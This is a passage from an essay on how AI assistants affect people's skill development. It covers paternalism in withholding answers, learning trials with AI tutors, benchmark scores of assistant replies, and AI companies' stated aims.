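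Timothy Gowers, another Fields medallist, agrees that people learn from problems they fail to solve. Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, recalls trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem at about 11. He began by looking at the gaps between cubes. The gaps between 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125 are 7, 19, 37 and 61. The gaps between those are 12, 18 and 24, and the next gaps are always 6. He found that repeating this with other powers also leads to a constant gap, and having played with the idea himself helped him understand the relevant lessons much better years later. If an assistant had told him within seconds that Euler had dealt with the cubes two centuries earlier, he might have stopped there.

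But Gowers didn't sign the declaration. He argues that some mathematicians mainly want to understand, while others, including himself, mainly want to solve problems and treat understanding as a means to that end. He doesn't want to tell a large share of his colleagues that they have the wrong temperament. Nguyen goes further and calls understanding a luxury "in some sense", since mathematicians already rely on theorems they have never fully understood.

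Their disagreement suggests that the value of doing something oneself depends partly on what the person wants from it. That value can be a strong reason for someone to work without help, but it gives other people very little reason to make her do so.

### May an assistant withhold an answer?

Paternalism means overriding someone's choice for her own good. Suppose Carla, 40, is learning Spanish before a move to Madrid. A landlord there emails her about a flat, and she asks an AI assistant to translate the email. She would learn more by struggling through it herself. Should a company build an assistant that gives her only hints?

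If we respect her present choice, the answer is no. Carla knows how tired she is, how much she wants the flat and whether she has already studied for two hours that day, and the assistant may have none of this information. She is also an adult asking for something harmless. The objection is that people often ask for help they know is bad for their learning, as the chess players did more and more each week, so Carla's request at eleven at night may be a poor guide to what she wants.

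Carla's settled goals might be a better guide. Suppose that in January she told the assistant to give her hints and never full translations, and in March she asks for a full translation. Holding her to the January instruction would respect a choice she made, just as Odysseus' crew respected his when they kept him tied to the mast. But the March request could be a lapse, or she could have changed her mind. If the assistant always obeys the January instruction, Carla could lose the flat, because the landlord may let it to someone else by morning while she is still working from hints. But if she can cancel the instruction at any time, she will sometimes do so out of laziness.

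We could instead ask what Carla would endorse if she knew how each kind of help affected her learning and had time to think calmly. On this view, her present wishes and her earlier plans both carry weight because each is some evidence of what she would endorse. But nobody can observe what she would choose under those conditions, so a designer has to guess and may attribute his own ideals to her.

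Well-informed people also reach different conclusions. The Next Web reports that Peter Scholze, a Fields medallist, thinks about his mathematical ideas without AI and avoids reading AI-generated text as best he can. The reason, according to a statement on the University of Edinburgh's website, is that ideas, like children, must grow over years. Nguyen also knows the technology and the mathematics, but he welcomes machine-made proofs. Neither seems to be missing a fact that would persuade him of the other's view.

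People can do some of this reflecting themselves. In a reader's comment at The Convivial Society, a former student of the philosopher Albert Borgmann recalls his advice that people should shape their surroundings carefully, because their surroundings will shape them in return. Nobody has the willpower to deliberate about every request, so it makes sense to decide in a calm moment, as Carla did with her January instruction. That instruction has more authority than a company's guess about her deeper wishes because she gave it herself.

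When an adult's choice mainly affects herself, an assistant should usually do what she asks now, unless she has asked for limits and hasn't withdrawn them. A company can tell her that a hint would teach her more and still give her the translation. The case for refusing is stronger when someone else could be harmed. A hospital that makes Priya practise without her guidance system is protecting patients, so it isn't being paternalistic. Parents and teachers may withhold answers from Ellie because she can't yet judge what she would be giving up, but their authority should shrink as she grows older.

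Leaving the choice to individuals also fails to protect some abilities. The medallists fear that if mathematicians stop working through one another's ideas, those ideas will no longer pass from person to person. Even if each mathematician's decision to hand the next proof to a machine is reasonable, together those decisions could leave students with nobody able to teach them. In his reply to the declaration on Proofs and Prompts, the mathematician Levent Doğan adds that universities have long rewarded people for publishing more papers. A young mathematician who wants to work as Scholze does must compete for jobs with people who let a machine write their papers. Whether she can refuse that help and still get a job depends on the people hiring.

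## How designers can tell good help from harmful help

An assistant should let adults keep the abilities they want to keep. Designers can't find out whether it does by asking people if they like it. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, people preferred the chatbot that took their side. The Turkish pupils with an open chatbot didn't notice that they had learned less.

Scores that people achieve with the assistant are a poor guide too. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* reports predictions of how fast people would solve logic puzzles alone, based on how fast they had solved them while help was available. The predictions were too high by 0.22 correctly placed objects a minute for people who had asked for help, and too low by 0.15 for people who hadn't.

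### A test that can detect harm

To find out whether help harms people, designers need to take it away, wait, and then test those people on new problems alongside others who never had the help. Trattner has turned these requirements into a protocol for testing AI tools that help people judge whether online claims are true.

Researchers first test everyone without AI, then randomly assign them to four groups. One group sees the AI's verdict before judging each claim. Another sees the evidence and must commit to a judgment before seeing the verdict. The other two groups don't use AI. One checks similar claims, and the other spends the same time on something unrelated. One or two weeks after practice, everyone judges new claims without AI.

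Trattner adds a measurement right after practice, in which researchers randomly let people use the tool on some new claims and not on others. The difference in results between the two sets of claims measures how much the tool helps while people have it, not how much skill they have lost.

Trattner illustrates the protocol with invented figures. Suppose the tool adds 20 percentage points while people use it, and these are the scores on the later test:

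| Practice | Accuracy later, without AI |
|---|---|
| Checking claims with AI | 70% |
| Checking claims without AI | 70% |
| Unrelated activity | 60% |

The people who practised with AI beat the people who didn't practise by 10 points and matched the people who practised without AI. This means they learned something, and using AI didn't reduce how much they learned. If the people who practised without AI had scored 80% instead, the AI users would still have learned something, but less than they could have without it. A company that compared its users only with people who hadn't practised would report the same 10-point gain in both cases.

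A trial's design can easily leave its results unclear, as in a study that Trattner describes. In it, 552 American adults practiced on ten health claims, and 474 of them came back about eight days later to judge sixteen new ones. Those who had to judge the evidence before seeing the AI's verdict did no better than those who saw the verdict first, and possibly slightly worse. But the study had no group without practice, so it can't show whether either method taught people anything. Accuracy also fell by 19 to 28 points when people lost the tool partway through a set of eight claims. The claims without the tool always came last, so tiredness may have contributed.

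### Scoring the assistant's replies

Trials like these take weeks, so researchers have also looked for quicker methods. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) scored how 25 language models replied to 3,000 messages from imaginary users. Its subject is human agency, which it defines as a person's capacity to shape her future deliberately through her own actions. One AI model wrote the messages and another marked the replies.

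| Behaviour | What a good reply does | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid value manipulation | Accepts the user's unusual values | 42.1% |
| Correct misinformation | Points out a false claim in the message | 39.6% |
| Defer important decisions | Leaves a major life choice to the user | 39.2% |
| Encourage learning | Guides the user without giving the answer | 33.5% |
| Maintain social boundaries | Declines to act as a partner or an adviser | 33.0% |
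| Ask clarifying questions | Asks for missing information | 24.2% |

In the learning tests, the imaginary user asks for guidance and says she doesn't want the answer. Each reply starts with 10 points. It loses 7 for giving the answer, 5 for a method that leaves the user nothing to work out, and 4 for asking no guiding questions. The typical reply explained everything in detail and then stated the answer, so most models didn't do what the user asked. Claude Opus 4.1 did best, with 62%, and GPT-5 scored 43%, though newer models may do better.

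The benchmark can detect when a model ignores a request for hints, but it can't show that hints help. A reply full of guiding questions would score well even if it baffled a beginner like Nadia, who needed to see a worked solution. Sturgeon and colleagues advise developers not to treat the scores as a target and suggest randomised trials of how the behaviours affect people.

### When coaching pays for itself

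Whether someone should want hints depends on how often she will need the skill. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that an assistant's coaching takes 20 minutes longer than getting the answer from it, but saves her 10 minutes each time she later has to do the task alone. She breaks even after doing it alone twice, so coaching saves time overall only if she does it more than twice.

Yusuf, an electrician, has just moved house and needs to fill in a parking permit form. He will probably never see the form again, so coaching him through it would waste 20 minutes. Fan and colleagues also accept that handing over a one-off, low-stakes task can be a sensible use of limited mental resources.

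Yusuf also has to trace faults in circuits, often in basements where his phone has no signal. If he does this alone once a week for 45 weeks, coaching saves him 430 minutes, or about seven hours, in the first year.

Only the faults he has to trace alone count. If he traces 50 faults a year but has a signal for 49 of them, he won't come out ahead until the third year. By then he may have forgotten what he learned. If the saving halves each time, from 10 minutes to 5 to 2.5, the total approaches 20 minutes but never reaches it.

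Minutes are also the wrong measure when a mistake could electrocute someone, because a single occasion without the assistant could justify many hours of practice. Trattner's conditions for worrying about retained skill include serious consequences, repeated use, something to learn and a real chance of having to do the task without the tool.

### Telling people how they have used the assistant

In *Designing Against Deskilling*, Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce copying without taking any help away. In August 2026, they had 704 adults in Britain practise on ten fraction problems and then solve six new ones alone in the same session. Some had no assistant, and the others had one that gave only guidance unless they explicitly asked for the answer.

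After each practice problem, some participants read a short AI-written message that described how they had used the assistant, explained what that meant for their practice and suggested something to notice about their own understanding. The researchers call this metacognitive feedback because it is meant to help people monitor their own thinking. Other participants earned points based on how much help they took. A correct answer was worth 10 points with no help or only guidance, 5 after asking for an intermediate result, and 1 after asking for the full answer. The points had no cash value.

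| Group | Practice problems on which people asked for the answer | Final problems solved alone |
|---|---|---|
| No assistant | – | 65% |
| Assistant only | 18% | 62% |
| Assistant and feedback | 13% | 67% |
| Assistant and points | 15% | 58% |
| Assistant, feedback and points | 10% | 64% |

Together, the two groups with feedback solved about 66% of the final problems, and the two groups with an assistant but no feedback solved about 60%. This evidence is promising but fairly weak. Maier and colleagues tested only for an improvement, as they had planned, and an ordinary 95% interval for the effect on the final test just includes zero. People with feedback also did no better than people who never had an assistant, so at best the feedback prevented a small loss.

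The feedback seems to have worked mainly by breaking a habit. After asking for one answer, people asked for the next one too 70% of the time without feedback and 56% of the time with it. But the feedback didn't make them better at predicting their own test scores, so they may have changed their behavior because they felt watched, not because they understood their abilities better. People who notice such a message over ten problems could also start dismissing it unread after ten weeks.

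The assistant gave guidance first, which may have mattered as much as the messages. Only 39% of the people who had the assistant without feedback or points asked for a full answer, whereas 61% of those with an assistant in Liu and colleagues' second fraction experiment used it mainly for answers. Maier and colleagues suspect that having to ask explicitly put people off, but they didn't test an assistant that volunteered answers. Their guess fits the trial in Turkey, where students whose tutor gave hints avoided the loss.

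Giving hints first has known weaknesses. Maier and colleagues cite research on older tutoring software in which students who kept asking for hints until the answer appeared tended to learn less. They also cite research in which withholding answers discouraged weaker students and made them more dependent on the system.

### Charging for help

Charging for requests is another way to discourage them. In the logic-puzzle experiment, 124 people had to put six objects in order, and some could pay to reveal one object's position. Participants earned 15 cents for each puzzle they solved. Each request cost one group 1.5 cents and another 2.7 cents.

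The group with cheaper help made an average of 6.7 requests in 20 minutes, compared with 3.3 for the group with more expensive help. Everyone then worked without help. People who had never had help available correctly placed 1.95 more objects per minute than at the start, compared with 1.66 more after more expensive help and 1.32 more after cheaper help. These differences are in the expected order, but chance could explain them. The evidence on speed is better. People who had cheaper help spent 112 seconds on each final puzzle, compared with 87 seconds after more expensive help and 92 after none, and were no more accurate.

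Once the researchers accounted for people's starting ability, how often they asked for help didn't predict how much they improved. The share of time they spent working before asking modestly predicted improvement. This suggests that designers should make people try first rather than make them pay for help. But people chose how long to try, so trying longer may not have caused the improvement, and the health-claims study found no benefit from requiring people to make a judgment before they saw the verdict.

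Charging points for help also discourages useful requests. In Maier and colleagues' experiment, guidance didn't use up any points, yet people who earned points tended to ask for less of it. They used the assistant on fewer problems overall and didn't solve more on the final test. In a classroom, charging points would most burden the students who need the most explanation.

### Choosing the next problem

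With hints, messages and prices, the learner still has to decide what to ask. In the Mack Institute's *Research Spotlight*, Angel Tsai-Hsuan Chung points out that students often don't know what to ask, because they don't know what they have misunderstood. Her team therefore built a tutor that chooses what a student practises next.

In 2025, Chung, Zhang and colleagues compared two ways of choosing practice problems in a five-month Python programming course at ten high schools in Taipei (*Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*). All the students had the same chatbot, which tried to avoid giving answers until they had made a real effort. Half of them, chosen at random, worked through a fixed sequence of problems from easy to hard. For the rest, an algorithm used their attempts and chatbot conversations to estimate how much they knew and how fast they were learning,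 then picked the difficulty of the next problem.

On a written exam with no devices, the students with personalised problems scored 0.15 standard deviations higher, which would put their average student ahead of about 56% of the other group. The true effect could plausibly be as small as 0.02 or as large as 0.28. Both groups completed about the same number of problems, and Chung and colleagues think the personalised group learned more because they spent longer on the problems and made more attempts. Personalisation raised beginners' scores by 0.22 standard deviations but made almost no difference for students who already knew some Python.

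Chung and colleagues say the gain equals six to nine months of schooling by some estimates. That conversion depends on how much students elsewhere typically gain in a year, and the researchers acknowledge that it may not suit every subject. The trial's length and its exam without AI make it better evidence than most. But The Hechinger Report notes that the students had volunteered, and the analysis left out more than a quarter of participants, including dropouts and students the researchers suspected of cheating. Because everyone had the chatbot, the trial shows that choosing problems well improves an AI tutor but doesn't test whether students learn more with an AI tutor than without one.

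### Withdrawing help as skill grows

In teaching, "scaffolding" means support that lets a learner do a task she couldn't yet do alone and that fades as she improves. Fan and colleagues include this fading in their definition. An assistant that answers the hundredth request for the same kind of help as fully as the first isn't providing scaffolding, however clear its explanations are.

An assistant could reduce its help with Nadia's equations in stages. It would show her one complete solution, then one with the last step missing, then only the first step, then a hint, and finally nothing. If she got stuck twice in a row, it would go back a stage. It would remove steps as she learns because of the expertise reversal effect.

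The assistant would have to see what Nadia can do alone, because her results with help can't show when to withdraw that help. Fan and colleagues suggest that after finishing a task, learners explain an answer without support to check their own understanding. An assistant could also use that explanation to decide how much help to give next time.

None of the trials described here tested fading by itself. Maier and colleagues' assistant followed the same rules on every problem, and Chung and colleagues' algorithm changed the problems while the chatbot's rules stayed the same. A trial could randomly assign students to hints that fade or hints that don't, then test them weeks later. Fading should be easiest in subjects like algebra, where software can mark each step, and harder for a eulogy or a business plan.

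### When an assistant should stay quiet

Some assistants also offer help before anyone asks, so their designers have to decide when the assistant should interrupt. A car may warn a driver about the walls of her own garage, which she has entered safely many times. After enough pointless warnings, she may ignore one that matters.

Steyvers and Mayer (2025), in *When not to help*, built a mathematical model of this problem. They define a user's engagement as the probability that she follows the next piece of advice. In their main simulation, advice she didn't need multiplies her engagement by 0.7, while advice that saves her from a mistake raises it by 30% of the distance to 1. The advice is always correct. Without it, she gets every familiar decision right but only 30% of unfamiliar ones.

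Suppose her engagement starts at 1 and three unnecessary warnings lower it to 0.7, then 0.49, then 0.34. If an unfamiliar decision comes next, she has a 34% chance of following the advice and being right. Otherwise, she decides alone and is right 30% of the time. Her overall chance of being right is 0.34 + 0.66 × 0.3, or about 54%. Without those warnings, her chance would have been 100%.

Steyvers and Mayer's planner can't observe engagement directly, so it estimates engagement from the user's decisions. It then simulates the effects of giving or withholding advice and picks whichever leads to more correct decisions over time. In a simulation that switched between familiar and unfamiliar decisions every 20 steps, users got 91% right with the planner, 85% with constant advice and 77% with none. The planner lost its advantage when users also made frequent mistakes on familiar decisions. If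 they got only 80% of those right alone, the best policy was to advise them every time.

No real people took part, and the model keeps the user's skill fixed. The planner stays quiet to keep her attention rather than to give her practice, so it leaves her alone with decisions she always gets right and steps in on unfamiliar ones, where she has the most to learn. A planner meant to build skill would sometimes let her try an unfamiliar task that was hard but within her reach. To plan for this, it would need something like Krakauer's equation for competence.

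### What Anthropic and OpenAI say they want

AI companies have published some of their aims for helpful behaviour. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out how Anthropic wants Claude to behave, and the company uses it in training. Claude is meant to give weight to a user's "long-term flourishing" as well as her immediate interests, without being paternalistic, and to respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives.

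These instructions would help with some requests more than others. If a student says she wants to learn to debug her code, a hint serves both her long-term interest and her stated wish. When Carla asks for a full translation late at night, the instructions conflict, and Claude has to judge which matters more.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for how its models should behave. OpenAI says it aims to benefit users, not to increase revenue or keep people on the site when that does them no good. This standard is useful for companion chatbots, which could keep people talking for hours, but less useful for homework help, because a student who copies an answer spends hardly any time on the site.

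Some assistants also have modes for learning, such as ChatGPT's Study Mode, Claude's Learning Mode and Google's Gemini Guided Learning. Maier and colleagues, citing company announcements rather than trials, describe these modes as emphasising guiding questions and support for the learner's own reasoning. A student who chooses one makes her preference explicit, so the assistant doesn't have to infer it. But the students who choose these modes may be the ones who would have resisted copying anyway, like the people in Liu and colleagues' experiment who ignored their assistant.

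The companies also have commercial reasons to give people what they ask for, since a customer who wants an answer may cancel her subscription if the assistant asks her a question instead. Askell and colleagues call Claude central to Anthropic's commercial success and warn that failing to help usually has a downside.

Sturgeon and colleagues suspect that incentives may already have affected how models handle relationships. Three Claude 3.5 models scored around 90% on maintaining social boundaries, but the later Claude Sonnet 4 scored 13%. We can't tell from the scores why Anthropic's models changed, and some people would see the newer behaviour as an improvement.

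Organisations that buy assistants could create the opposite incentive. Trattner suggests they ask whether a system improves decisions now, how people perform when it is unavailable, and whether repeated use strengthens or weakens their independent performance. A school or hospital has good reason to pay for an assistant that does well on all three, while a student with an essay due tomorrow mainly cares whether it helps now.

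### Easier tools and unknown goals

Even a well-designed assistant can't stop people from using a different one. Chung and colleagues disabled copying and pasting on their platform and held the exam without devices. A school can impose these limits, but a company can't impose them on someone at home. A trial on a closed platform may therefore overestimate how much a hint-giving assistant would help in ordinary life. To check this, researchers would have to let people use other tools as they normally do and record how often they switch.

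Limits that people choose for themselves may last longer, since someone who wants to learn has less reason to get around them. Many of the chess players said they would rather train without tips. An assistant could let people set such limits before they start and require a short wait before they change them. Carla could still get her translation that night, but she would have to wait a little first.

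An assistant also rarely knows what its user is trying to achieve. A request for a formula could come from a student practising for an exam or a shopkeeper closing her accounts. The assistant could find out with one short question, but Sturgeon and colleagues note that experienced users may prefer an immediate answer based on a guess. It would probably be enough to ask once, when someone starts a course or keeps returning with the same kind of problem, and to remember the reply.

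Liu and colleagues object that user-facing fixes are only "band-aids". They have a point, since a message about practice doesn't change what the developer trained the assistant to do.

Developers could instead reward help that leaves people better at working alone, but the result of an unaided test may take weeks, while a thumbs up arrives within seconds. Chung and colleagues partly avoided this delay by having their algorithm estimate what each student knew after every exercise. They could do that because their software marked every answer in a single course. Most requests to a general assistant are not followed by a test of what the person can do alone.
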